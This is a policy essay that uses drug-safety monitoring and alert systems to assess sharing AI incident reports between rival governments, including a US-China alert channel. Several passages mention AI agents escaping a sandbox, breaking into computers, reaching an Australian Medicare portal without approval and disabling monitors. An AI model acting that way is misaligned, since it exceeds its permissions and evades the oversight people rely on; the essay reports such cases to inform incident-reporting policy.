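### From a flag to a warning

Statistical tests alone flag far too many drug-event pairs to review. Panajotovikj and Mestres counted about 1.2 million pairs in VigiBase that passed a common PRR test, or 16% of all reported pairs. Some flags have caused needless alarm. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes an apparent link between statins and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, that neither an FDA investigation nor later studies confirmed.

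UMC therefore ranks pairs with vigiRank, a program it adopted in 2014. The ranking depends on disproportionality and on how complete and recent the reports are, how many countries they come from and whether they include a written account of the case. *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) compares vigiRank's first results with those of the earlier method.

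| | Disproportionality alone, 2009–2013 | vigiRank, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that staff assessed | 1,592 | 194 |
| Pairs that experts then studied in depth | 215 | 18 |
| Signals that UMC issued | 19 (1.2%) | 6 (3.1%) |

The improvement is probably real, but six signals are few, and UMC had also changed its staff and working methods between the two periods. The comparison can't show how many harms either method missed. Even with the better method, about 97% of the first assessments produced no signal.

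People make the decisions after the ranking. At UMC, research staff first discard effects already on the label and pairs that look like coincidences. A doctor checks each case the staff want to take further, and clinical experts then study the reports in depth. In the 2014 round, the experts finished within 15 months of the first screening.

The European process has similar stages. In 2025 its software produced 14,555 monitoring reports on 2,799 active substances, according to the European Medicines Agency. Of the 1,201 potential signals that Agency staff reviewed in detail, 68% came from this screening, 27% from the medical literature and 4% from regulators elsewhere. The staff closed 894, kept 99 under observation and sent 33 to the Agency's safety committee. They were still working on the other 175 at the end of the year. The table also includes signals from member states.

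| Outcome of the 60 signals by the end of 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Change to the product information | 26 |
| Routine monitoring only | 12 |
| Assessment still under way | 21 |
| Formal review of the product's benefits and risks | 1 |

One of the 26 changes, for the schizophrenia drug clozapine, also led to a letter to health professionals. A formal review can end in restrictions, suspension or withdrawal, but the system mostly produces smaller changes, such as a new line about appendicitis in a leaflet.

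Drug companies added little when the EU included them in this screening. In a pilot between 2018 and 2025, companies that monitored selected substances in EudraVigilance sent 61 separate signal notifications. Regulators judged 13 valid and confirmed one. These figures may understate what the companies found, because they had other ways to report safety concerns. Still, the pilot suggests that an AI office would need its own analysts even if developers could search a shared database.

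### Shared evidence, separate decisions

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) sends its signals to national centres first and publishes them later (UMC, *Communicating signals*). Each country then weighs the signal alongside its own evidence. Under the Australian regulator's procedure for vaccines (TGA, 2025), staff check whether VigiBase shows an IC025 above zero, whether doctors have published similar cases, and whether foreign regulators have added the effect to product labels. They must also consider timing, dose and other possible causes.

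Regulators can examine much the same evidence and reach different decisions. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia, and found that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. Heart attacks are common in people with diabetes, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame the drug, and the evidence against it came mainly from trials and patient records. On 23 September 2010 the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending sales of rosiglitazone, while the FDA kept it on the market but restricted it to patients who could not control their diabetes with other drugs.

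Later evidence made the American decision look better. Outside researchers re-examined a large trial and found no higher risk of heart attack than with standard diabetes drugs, and the FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013. The drug did not return to the European market. If the danger had been as great as it seemed in 2010, the FDA's caution about withdrawing the drug would have harmed the Americans who were still taking it.

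Such disagreements continue. The one formal review in the 2025 table was of a live vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease. It followed reports that elderly people had been hospitalised with serious reactions. European regulators stopped the vaccine's use in people aged 65 and over, then lifted that ban in July 2025. A month later, the FDA suspended the vaccine's US licence.

Igho Onakpoya, Carl Heneghan and Jeffrey Aronson (2016) reviewed 462 medicines withdrawn for safety reasons between 1953 and 2013. Only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in a single country. Withdrawals were least likely in Africa. Some of these medicines were not sold in every country, so these figures somewhat exaggerate how much countries disagreed. The median time from the first report of a reaction to the first withdrawal anywhere was six years.

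Governments can share evidence more easily when each decides for itself how to act on it, because sending a report does not mean giving up control of their own markets. Each country can also keep a risky drug if it has no good alternative, and one regulator's mistake does less damage. But patients are worse off in countries whose regulators act late or lack the staff to act at all.

That harm would spread further with AI. A dangerous drug left on sale in one country mostly injures people there, but an AI agent left running in one country can break into computers in another. OpenAI's agent reached an Australian Medicare portal without anyone in Australia having approved it. A government could reasonably accept a rival's right to judge the risk to the rival's own citizens and still object when that judgment puts other countries at risk.

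### What an analyst would compare for AI

An analyst of AI incidents could use the same formulas with a model in place of the drug and a coded harm in place of the reaction. Choosing a fair comparison would be difficult. Coding agents will account for nearly all reports of deleted files, because most chatbots can't delete any. Comparing a coding agent with every other AI product would repeat the mistake with insulin and stroke. The analyst should compare it with other coding agents that have similar permissions.

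How broadly the harm is defined also changes the result. For the cancer treatment tisagenlecleucel, Fusaroli and colleagues found three reports of "respiratory tract infection" when two were expected. When they added related terms such as pneumonia, they found 109 reports when 83 were expected, which was enough for a flag. For another drug, a nerve disorder stood out under a narrow term but not in the broad category. An analyst should therefore test both "payment to unintended recipient" and the broader group of agent actions that affect the wrong person, though each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm.

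Reports can also distort the data by listing the condition a drug treats, or the task a model was assigned, as a harm. Doctors prescribe lanadelumab only for hereditary angioedema, a swelling disorder, yet VigiBase has 1,707 reports of that disorder as an adverse event with the drug, against 0.6 expected. Many of these reports probably list the reason for treatment as a side effect. A model that developers often use for hacking tests would have a similarly inflated count if the people classifying reports recorded every break-in it was told to carry out as an incident.

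Analysts also have to choose whether to look for patterns in a single model version or in its whole family. A fault may exist in only one version, but few people will have reported on that version. Pooling reports across the family gives analysts more data but weakens the pattern. If one of five equally used versions causes a harm five times as often as each of the others, the family's average rate is only 1.8 times that of the other four.

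### How many reports, and how quickly

The IC025 formula gives a rough idea of how much data an AI database would need. The calculation below assumes that 2% of all reports describe the harm in question, and that people file five coded reports a week about the model version.

| True excess over other models | Reports of this harm | All reports about the version | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
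| 2 times | 13 | 325 | 65 weeks |
| 3 times | 7 | 117 | 23 weeks |
| 5 times | 4 | 40 | 8 weeks |
| 10 times | 3 | 15 | 3 weeks |

These are the smallest numbers that would produce a flag if the reports matched the true excess exactly. Random variation will often delay the flag. The calculation also depends on people reporting every model equally readily, which is unlikely when a model has been in the news.

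A developer that replaced a version after six months would do so long before anyone could detect a doubling. A tenfold excess would show up in time if analysts screened the data weekly and reviewed flags within days. UMC's in-depth assessments could take longer than the version's commercial life. A late finding would still have some value if the replacement had inherited the fault or customers were still running the old version.

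Current AI incident databases are too small to reveal the subtler patterns. The 325 reports in the first row equal more than a quarter of the incidents the AI Incident Database held in October 2025. Its records have no common codes, and because they come largely from the news, a scandal about one company could produce the same false excess as the vaccine scare. A surge of deepfake reports could mask other cases of impersonation, and would make unrelated harms look unusually frequent by lowering their expected numbers. Analysts could screen deepfakes separately, as the MHRA does with vaccines.

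Direct reports from users could provide enough data for common harms. If one in 100,000 users of a chatbot with 100 million users filed a report each week, 1,000 reports would arrive weekly, enough for analysts to detect a doubling within days under the same assumptions. Flattery, wrong refunds and invented legal citations might be common enough to track this way. Usage figures would be better, but analysts could use disproportionality to decide where to look while developers keep those figures private.

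### When one case is enough

For rare and severe harms, waiting for a statistical excess would be a mistake. The IC025 test requires at least three reports, so it would not flag the first two times an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers. Even a third incident might not be enough if other models had done the same.

Drug safety experts have acted because the cases were strong, even without more reports than expected. In 2009 UMC issued a signal that montelukast, an asthma drug, might make skin unusually sensitive to light. There were only 16 reports, but they came from eight countries, and 15 listed montelukast as the only suspected drug. In four patients the reaction cleared when they stopped taking it, and in two of those it returned when they started again. Even with data to the end of 2024, Fusaroli and colleagues found slightly fewer reports than expected, 31 against 37.

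AI investigators could sometimes learn even more from a single case by replaying it, as AISI did with the attack on the software project. They can also check whether the behaviour recurs and whether other models share it, which helps guard against overreacting to one dramatic story.

Reviewers in each country would need the full record of such a case. A count of cases is much easier to share with a rival country, but that country's experts couldn't use it to judge whether a single case justified shutting a system down.

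## Why rival states keep contributing

The United States, Russia and China had all joined the WHO programme by the late 1990s, and they remained members through the end of 2025 despite a trade war, a bitter dispute over the origin of COVID-19 and sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine. Their continued membership could encourage governments that want to pool AI incident reports, though the amount each country contributes is a better test, because a country can stay in the programme while sending very little.

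### What members send and what they get

A government joins by naming a national centre to handle drug safety and deal with WHO. Members should send their reports at least every quarter, in a format compatible with the E2B reporting standard, according to *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*, by Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC). In return they get VigiFlow, software for recording and storing reports, and VigiLyze, which lets them search and analyse all members' pooled reports. They also get training, early, informal notice of possible safety problems, and a say in the programme's policy. UMC "asks" for the reports, and its description of the terms mentions no minimum number or penalty for sending few.

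Small countries have the most to gain from pooling reports. Belize, for example, has fewer than half a million people, so it will seldom detect a rare harm from its own reports alone.

Belize joined as an associate member in 2020. Associate status is for countries that WHO has accepted but that cannot yet send compatible reports. Belize became a full member in June 2026, and the Pan American Health Organization's *Belize Achieves Full Membership in the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* (2026) names better data exchange as a key reason. The organization, which is WHO's regional office for the Americas, had helped Belize connect its system to VigiBase, so an outside body did some of the work of making Belize's reports usable by other members.

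### Who runs the pool and who can look inside

UMC is a foundation that works under an agreement between WHO and the Swedish government. According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Scientifically and financially independent*, WHO and Sweden each appoint three members of its board, and the chief executive answers to the board. No country gets a seat for the reports it sends, and the United States, which has been the largest contributor of reports for years, appoints no members directly.

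UMC has around 200 staff, according to Swapcard's 2026 profile *Uppsala Monitoring Centre*. It funds itself by selling products and services, and its only other outside funding is grants for specific projects. A government therefore can't threaten UMC's budget by withholding a subscription. The weakness of this model is that drug companies buy WHODrug licences, so some of UMC's income comes from the industry whose products it monitors.

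Anyone can see totals from VigiBase on a public website, and national centres can see much more through VigiLyze. Outside researchers need permission for more than these totals. *Real-world safety of first-line enfortumab vedotin plus pembrolizumab in advanced urothelial carcinoma* used American data downloaded for free, but its VigiBase data required a signed data use agreement with UMC.

Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *VigiBase Custom Searches* states that every data release comes with a document explaining the data's limitations. Researchers repeat the warning when they publish. For example, *Development, assessment and educational impact of a blended e-learning training program* notes that the likelihood that a drug caused the event varies between cases. These warnings probably make it easier for a government to share an unproven suspicion about one of its own companies, though newspapers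 can still misuse the totals.

### What Europe holds back

European law requires the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to make reports from the EU promptly available to the WHO programme. EMA has sent them regularly since 2017, according to its *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO*, but it removes some details first. The table shows what each group can see under the *European Medicines Agency policy on access to EudraVigilance data for medicinal products* (2025).

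| Detail in the report | Regulators inside the European system | UMC, and foreign regulators on request |
|---|---|---|
| Codes for the drug, the event and the reason for treatment | Yes | Yes |
| Dose and treatment dates | Yes | Yes |
| Each causality assessment, with its source and method | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the reaction returned on restarting | Yes | Yes |
| Batch number | Yes | No |
| Written account of the case | Yes | No |
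| Comments by the reporter and the sender | Yes | No |

Europe withholds details such as written accounts and batch numbers from its reports to protect patients' privacy, which makes VigiBase somewhat less useful to everyone. UMC's ranking program gives extra weight to reports with a written account, so these reports don't receive it. Without batch numbers, UMC also can't tell whether ten European patients who fell ill all received tablets from the same faulty batch.

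A 2015 arrangement lets European officials share other confidential material with WHO, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *EC, EU and WHO share 'need to know' private drug data* (2015). Only people who need to know the information may receive it, and the arrangement does not override commercial secrecy. In some cases, whoever supplied the information must agree before anyone passes it on. A similar condition could be useful for AI incidents.

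### Reports that travel inside companies

Reports of drug harms also reach foreign regulators without any government sending them. Suppose a patient in Shanghai takes an American company's drug and suffers liver failure, which the label doesn't mention. If the company also sells the drug in Europe, it must report the case to both the FDA and the European database within 15 days, even if Chinese officials forward nothing.

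This route carries a lot of reports. Excluding COVID-19 vaccine reports, Panajotovikj and Mestres found that about a fifth of the reports in FAERS come from outside the Americas, including 13.8% from Europe and 6.2% from the Western Pacific.

Companies' reports to foreign regulators can also carry details that a government meant to keep at home. In 2022 EMA learned that companies had downloaded written accounts of European patients' cases and sent them to the FDA without removing personal data. The accounts then appeared on the public websites of two American agencies, according to EMA's *Letter to QPPVs International Transfer of ICSRs from EV and GDPR* (2022). EMA had withheld this part of each report from UMC. To see such accounts, companies must now promise to disguise patients' identities in any report that a foreign regulator requires.

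The company route has a gap. If a Chinese company sells a drug only in China, no foreign regulator can require a report about it, so other countries depend on what the Chinese government chooses to share.

### What China and Russia contribute

Czechoslovakia is listed alongside nine Western countries as a founder of the programme in 1968. Its participation shows that a communist government could join, but it is weak evidence of cooperation between rivals because the Soviet Union stayed out.

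Recent figures allow a better test. Romanov, Baidikova and colleagues (2026), in *Global Pharmacovigilance*, counted the reports, excluding duplicates, that reached VigiBase between 2017 and 2025, and named the top three countries in each three-year period. The table gives approximate numbers of reports, calculated from their percentages. For a country outside the top three, the third-place figure is an upper limit.

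| | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 7.4 million | 12.3 million | 10.3 million |
| United States | 3.2 million (43.8%) | 4.7 million (38.0%) | 3.0 million (29.3%) |
| South Korea | 780,000 (10.5%) | At most 810,000 | 1.3 million (12.3%) |
| China | 550,000 (7.4%) | 1.0 million (8.3%) | At most 400,000 |

China collects far more reports than it sends to VigiBase. In 2025 it received over 2.7 million, up more than 5% on the year before, according to GMT8 Press' *People over the age of 65 are at high risk* (2026), which cites the Chinese regulator. Two years at that rate come to more than five million reports, but VigiBase received at most 400,000 from China in three years, so China passed on fewer than one in ten. South Korea, with about 52 million people, sent at least three times as many reports as China.

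The reason for the gap is unclear. China may send reports in large, irregular batches, so a late delivery could raise the total again. It may be slow to translate and recode them, or Chinese law may discourage sharing. Two laws from 2021 restrict the export of personal data and forbid organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Reports dropped soon after these laws, but the timing alone doesn't show that the laws caused the drop. The privacy law exempts anonymised information, and neither law forbids the Chinese regulator from sending anonymised reports to Uppsala.

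Even less is known about Russia. It has never been in the top three, so it contributed at most 400,000 reports in the latest period, and possibly only a tiny fraction of that. Russia requires companies to store its citizens' personal data in the country and to notify the authorities before transferring it abroad. Little public information exists about how complete the Russian or Chinese reports are. Romanov and colleagues, at a university in Moscow, used VigiLyze to analyse data up to the end of 2025, so researchers in Russia could still use the pool almost four years after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

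Contributions to VigiBase are uneven across regions. Excluding COVID-19 vaccine reports, 43.7% of reports come from the Americas, 26.7% from Europe and 21.1% from the Western Pacific, which includes China, Japan and South Korea. South-East Asia supplies 4.1%, the Eastern Mediterranean 2.9% and Africa 1.6%, although about one in seven people live in WHO's African region.

Rival governments have stayed in the same programme for decades without having to contribute equally, and the programme appears never to have expelled a member for sending too few reports. This has kept countries in, but it also means that an analyst who finds no Chinese reports of a particular harm can infer almost nothing about whether that harm has occurred in China.

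### The American exit

The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026. It had already stopped funding the organisation and withdrawn its staff, and it was replacing joint work with direct arrangements between governments, according to the US health department's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). The department said the government would now deal with WHO "solely in a limited fashion to effectuate withdrawal". The announcement does not mention drug monitoring.

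No public source confirms whether the FDA still sends its reports to VigiBase. The announcement seems to rule out routine work on a WHO programme. But the reports go to UMC, a Swedish foundation, and sending them there need not involve WHO's headquarters. By the end of 2025, VigiBase contained 54.7% of the reports in FAERS, but these had built up over many years, so the figure can't show what happened after January. A count of the American reports that reached UMC after the withdrawal would answer the question.

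If the FDA has stopped sending reports, VigiBase has lost about a million a year, or nearly three in ten of its new reports. The damage might be smaller than those figures suggest, because the FDA's new platform publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*), and analysts in Uppsala or Beijing can read them there. But a public copy is harder to merge with VigiBase and may leave out fields that the FDA would have sent directly.

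The United States would lose access to VigiLyze and to informal early warnings. It would still receive foreign cases from multinational companies, because American law requires the companies to report them. A consultant who spoke to PharmTech (2026) expected most companies to keep following FDA, EMA and ICH rules in the short term, but worried that reduced American involvement would gradually weaken common standards. ICH is separate from WHO, so leaving WHO does not mean leaving ICH.

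Other countries carried on, and in May 2026 WHO's member states backed a resolution on pharmacovigilance that stresses early detection of harm, according to WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification*. The resolution is a sign of political support, but it doesn't replace a million reports a year.

The American exit could become the best evidence for or against the pharmacovigilance model. If American reports have kept arriving, technical cooperation can survive a complete political break. If they have stopped, the system has lost its largest contributor for reasons that had little to do with drug safety, and an AI incident reporting system that depended on two or three countries would be much more exposed to such a loss.

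### Why governments take part

Some of the reasons states contribute are documented. EU countries contribute because the law requires it. UMC offers tools that a poor country could not easily build, and PAHO lists access to international analyses among the benefits for Belize. Recognition also seems to matter. Saudi Arabia, already the third-largest contributor, signed an agreement to connect its national database to the WHO system during its health minister's official visit to Sweden in November 2025, according to the Saudi drug regulator (SFDA, 2025).

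Other explanations are plausible but rest on inference:

- **Low cost.** A national centre collects reports for its own patients anyway, and once its software produces E2B files, sending another copy is cheap. This can't be the whole story, or China would send more.
- **Reciprocity.** Countries may contribute because they expect others to. But a member that sends little seems to keep its access, so the incentive is weak.
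- **Professional ties.** Staff from national centres attend the same courses and annual meetings. They may think of a foreign counterpart as a colleague with the same problem, whatever their foreign ministries think.
- **Little military value.** A thousand reports of nausea tell a rival nothing about a country's army. At worst they embarrass a company, or a government that is promoting its own vaccine abroad.

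The last explanation is probably the most important for AI, although nobody has tested it. Governments have had few reasons to keep drug reports secret, so it is unclear whether they would keep contributing to the programme if they had a strong one.

### What an AI incident report could reveal

An AI incident report can be useful to an adversary. A full report on the Hugging Face breach, written before anyone had fixed the flaw that let OpenAI's agents out, would have shown a foreign intelligence agency how to exploit that flaw. It would also have revealed that OpenAI had an unreleased model and roughly how good that model was at breaking into computers.

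Companies have their own reasons for secrecy. To explain why an agent misbehaved, an investigator may need its system prompt, its tools and details of its training, all of which a competitor would like to have. The victim may also object to sharing details. A power company would not want a foreign government to learn how an agent got into its control room.

Getting rival states to contribute is harder for AI because its leading developers are concentrated in fewer countries. Switzerland, Denmark, Japan, India and many other countries have large drug companies, and a national centre often reports on a product that a foreign company made. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States or China. Each government would be reporting mainly on its own companies, which it sees as part of its national strength, and its rival would be the most interested reader of those reports.

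Reporting through companies would also work less well for AI. Multinational drug makers sell in both the United States and China and must report to both regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so no Chinese rule would make them report an American incident to Beijing. Americans can download many Chinese models for free, but the developers may never learn what happens when the models run on other people's computers.

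Europe could provide a partial substitute. The EU's reporting duties apply to any company that offers a sufficiently capable general-purpose model there, wherever it is based, so a Chinese developer would have the same duty as OpenAI. The AI Office could therefore end up holding serious incident reports from both Chinese and American companies. The AI Act requires it to protect trade secrets, but allows it to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to suitable safeguards. The United States and China would probably not both sign such an agreement, and if they did, companies would probably report less candidly.

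The secrecy objection does not apply equally to every incident. If a shop's AI agent refunds the wrong customers or a chatbot invents a court case, the report contains little that a rival could use. Governments could share thousands of such reports with no more risk than sharing drug reports. But they would most want to hide incidents such as escapes and break-ins, which are often the ones other countries most need to know about.

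### Ways to share less

A government could redact its reports as EMA does, by sending coded fields without the written account. It would report that an agent had left its sandbox, how severe the result was and which safeguards were on, but leave out the method, the prompt and the victim's name.

Redaction works less well when there are few possible sources. On its public website, EMA replaces the worldwide case number because the original often contains a country code that could help someone identify the patient or the reporter. A developer would be easier to identify than one patient among millions, because there are perhaps a dozen developers whose agents could carry out a sophisticated break-in. A competent analyst would need about a day to identify the developer from "An American developer's unreleased model escaped in July." If the report leaves out the flaw that the agent used, other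 developers can't check whether they have it too.

Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A similar delay would suit AI incidents that involve a specific flaw, since the details are much less dangerous once the flaw is fixed. The delay would also hide a developer's latest abilities for a while.

But warnings lose value as quickly as secrets do. Under the assumptions used earlier for an AI database, analysts would need about 23 weeks of reports to detect that one model version causes a harm three times as often as others. If reports were delayed by 90 days, analysts would detect the harm after about 36 weeks, when a developer that replaces its models every six months would already have withdrawn the version. Other countries may also be at risk while they wait for a warning, as Australia was before it heard about the Medicare breach.

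Governments could exchange only quarterly totals, such as the number of agents that disabled a monitor, much as insurers in Sentinel share only totals about their patients. This may be enough for frequent harms.

Small totals reveal too much. If a country reports one model escape in a quarter, others will try to work out whose model it was. Statistical agencies often withhold counts below about five for this reason, but the most serious incidents are rare, so this rule would hide most of them. Totals are also easy to falsify. A foreign regulator can compare what a government says about a drug with what companies and patients report elsewhere. But if China or the United States reported zero escapes, the other would have few ways to check.

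An independent foundation like the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) could receive fuller reports from two rival governments than they would share with each other, compare them and return only its conclusions. If both governments trusted the foundation, neither would have to trust the other with its raw data.

If someone stole all of VigiBase, patients' privacy would suffer, but no country would become easier to attack. A database of unfixed AI weaknesses would be a prime target for spies, so its host would need very strong security. The host's location would matter too. Sweden was neutral when UMC opened there in 1978, but it joined NATO in 2024. Drug reporting seems to have survived the change, since researchers in Moscow were still using UMC's tools afterwards. But China might not agree to send reports about its most advanced models to a host in a NATO country.

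The host would also need money. UMC can support itself because drug companies need its dictionary. An AI foundation would have nothing to sell at first, so it would depend on governments that might leave or developers that would prefer less scrutiny.

The host could reassure both governments by passing on nothing without the sender's permission, as in the European arrangement with WHO. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each report that an agent escaped through the same package service. The host would see the match and could ask each for permission to warn the other. If either refused, the host would have to keep quiet about a flaw it knew was putting both countries at risk.

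## Urgent warnings between governments

A pooled database is too slow for emergencies. Members of the WHO programme may send reports as rarely as once a quarter, and UMC's experts can take a year or more to study a suspected problem. If a batch of syrup is poisoning children, regulators abroad need the batch number that day. Regulators therefore also run alert systems, which officials use to send each other short messages about a specific danger.

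### How a drug alert works

In the EU, any national regulator that finds a dangerous defect in a medicine can send a rapid alert. The regulator first puts the defect in one of three classes.

| Class | Defect | Who gets the alert, and when |
|---|---|---|
| I | Could kill or seriously harm a patient | Every authority on the contact list, at the same time as the action at home |
| II | Could cause illness or the wrong treatment | Countries that probably received the batch, within 24 hours of the action at home |
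| III | Unlikely to cause significant harm | Usually nobody |

The contact list includes some regulators outside the EU. The sender fills in a standard form with the product, batch number, manufacturer, defect, countries of export and action taken so far, plus the name and telephone number of a contact who can answer questions. Recipients must check whether the batch reached their market, but each decides for itself whether to recall it. European regulators have a separate rapid alert for urgent new side effects of medicines that have no manufacturing defect.

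WHO's medical product alerts reach more countries but have less force. Only WHO issues them, usually after a national regulator has reported a substandard or fake product and a laboratory has confirmed the problem. An alert contains the product's name, batch numbers, photographs, test results and where inspectors found it. WHO asks countries to search for the product, remove it and report back, but it can't make them.

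For more serious events, the International Health Regulations do impose duties. Every country must name an office that WHO can reach at any hour. A country must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade. WHO can also ask a government about a rumour, and the government must send at least a first reply within 24 hours.

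### Heparin, 2008

Heparin is a blood thinner made from pig intestines. In November 2007, dialysis patients at a children's hospital in Missouri began to have sudden allergic reactions. The state told the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on 7 January 2008, and ten days later Baxter, which made the heparin, began to recall nine lots. Blossom and colleagues investigated the outbreak and counted 152 reactions in 113 patients across 13 states through the end of January (*New England Journal of Medicine*, December 2008).

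Baxter supplied about half the heparin in the United States, and the FDA feared that a full recall would leave surgeons and dialysis clinics without any. Baxter therefore kept some products on sale until the end of February. The active ingredient came from a factory in Changzhou, China, which the FDA had never inspected because it had confused the factory with a similarly named one.

In early March, before chemists had identified the contaminant, the FDA published the test methods that revealed it, so foreign regulators could check their own supplies. German authorities found contaminated heparin from a different company, and 11 countries eventually found some. On 19 March the FDA named the contaminant as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a much cheaper substance that standard tests could not distinguish from heparin. Someone had probably added it on purpose, but no government has publicly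 identified who.

On 21 April, Chinese officials in Washington disputed that the contaminant had caused the reactions. They said some patients had reacted to heparin in which no contaminant had been found, and they asked to inspect Baxter's American plant. The objection was reasonable, although heparin can occasionally cause allergic reactions by itself. Two days later, Kishimoto and colleagues published experiments in which the contaminant lowered blood pressure in pigs and activated the same chemical pathway in human plasma, which made the Chinese position hard to defend. By then the FDA had received reports of 81 deaths since January 2007 in patients who had allergic symptoms or a sharp fall in blood pressure after receiving heparin. These were case reports, so the number of deaths caused by contamination is unknown.

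Both sides acted despite the dispute. China's regulator had already ordered tighter checks on heparin producers in March. The FDA opened its first overseas office in Beijing that November, and soon afterwards American, European and Australian regulators began a trial in which they shared inspection plans and reports for ingredient factories.

The longest early delay was inside the United States, where seven weeks passed between the first reactions and the call to the CDC. After that, the warning spread fairly fast because patients reacted within minutes of an injection and dialysis staff could see that several were affected. A contaminant that caused cancer ten years later would have been far harder to trace.

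### Cough syrup since 2022

Diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol are industrial solvents that destroy the kidneys. They can get into children's syrups when a manufacturer buys a cheap or mislabelled ingredient and doesn't test it. About 70 children died in a 2022 outbreak in Gambia. A kidney specialist there told the health ministry about a cluster of young children with kidney failure on 26 July. Gambia had no laboratory that could test medicines, so it sent samples abroad. WHO told India's regulator about the suspected syrups on 29 September and issued a public alert on 5 October, 71 days after the specialist's warning.

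WHO named four products from one Indian company, Maiden Pharmaceuticals. In December 2022, India's drug controller wrote to WHO that Indian tests had found no contamination, and complained that WHO's statement had damaged the reputation of the country's medicines. A joint investigation by Gambia and the CDC concluded in March 2023 that contaminated imported medicines had probably caused the outbreak.

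In Indonesia, children had also been dying of unexplained kidney failure. The drug regulator at first pointed out that none of the four syrups was registered there. But doctors had an idea of what to look for from the Gambian case, and they found the same poisons in sick children. On 19 October, two weeks after the alert, Indonesia suspended sales of all liquid medicines. More than 200 children died. The contaminated products were Indonesian, so officials who searched only for the four syrups named in the alert would not have found them.

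That December, Uzbekistan linked 18 deaths to a syrup from another Indian company. WHO issued an alert the following month, and an Uzbek court later put the toll at 68. Since June 2023, India has required government-approved laboratories to test cough syrup before export, but this did not protect children in India, where at least 20 died in October 2025 after taking contaminated syrup.

One alert did come before any known death. In April 2023 an Australian government laboratory found the poisons in a syrup from the Marshall Islands, and WHO warned other countries within weeks. This was possible because the laboratory tested the syrup before any child was known to be sick. For AI, the closest equivalent is a near miss that a developer or evaluator discovers during a test.

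### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to open an alert route for AI, but have published very little about it. On 20 September 2026, just after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that the two had discussed AI but did not mention the proposal. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), American officials kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although this was the topic China most wanted to discuss.

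After Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes their texts side by side. They are almost identical, but the White House wrote "SI incidents", for President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", where the Chinese government wrote "AI incidents". Neither government defined an incident. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication.

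It is unclear how firm the agreement was. A week later, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something Washington would propose. Bessent gave the fullest public description so far in a speech on 10 November. According to *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (Newsroom America, 2026), he expected a direct channel for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. Xinhua's account of the speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), covers the dialogue but not the channel.

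Bessent's November description, which differs from his September proposal, works best for a model that its developer still controls. If a criminal in Ohio used a freely downloadable Chinese model to attack a power grid, that would certainly be a national security incident. But it's not obvious that the model would still count as China's, or that Beijing would know about the attack.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global AI rules there, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but he did not mention the incident channel in the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent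 says* (2026).

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not show who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government appears to have answered these questions publicly by early December, though they may have settled more in private, and some secrecy about a crisis line is normal. But an AI company that discovers an incident can't tell from the public record whether its government would want to pass on a warning or which official to call. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

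A wider agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, has a similar gap because its signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Six countries, among them France and Canada, signed it on 9 November with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The companies' signatures may be the most useful part, because a developer usually learns of an incident before any government does.

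### Can an alert channel work alone?

A crisis line can work without a shared database. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, when they shared almost no information. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership why the planes were in the air, so that it would not mistake them for an intervention in the war. The drug cases also suggest that a shared database is not always necessary. Doctors detected both the heparin and the Gambian poisonings by noticing several similar patients, without help from VigiBase.

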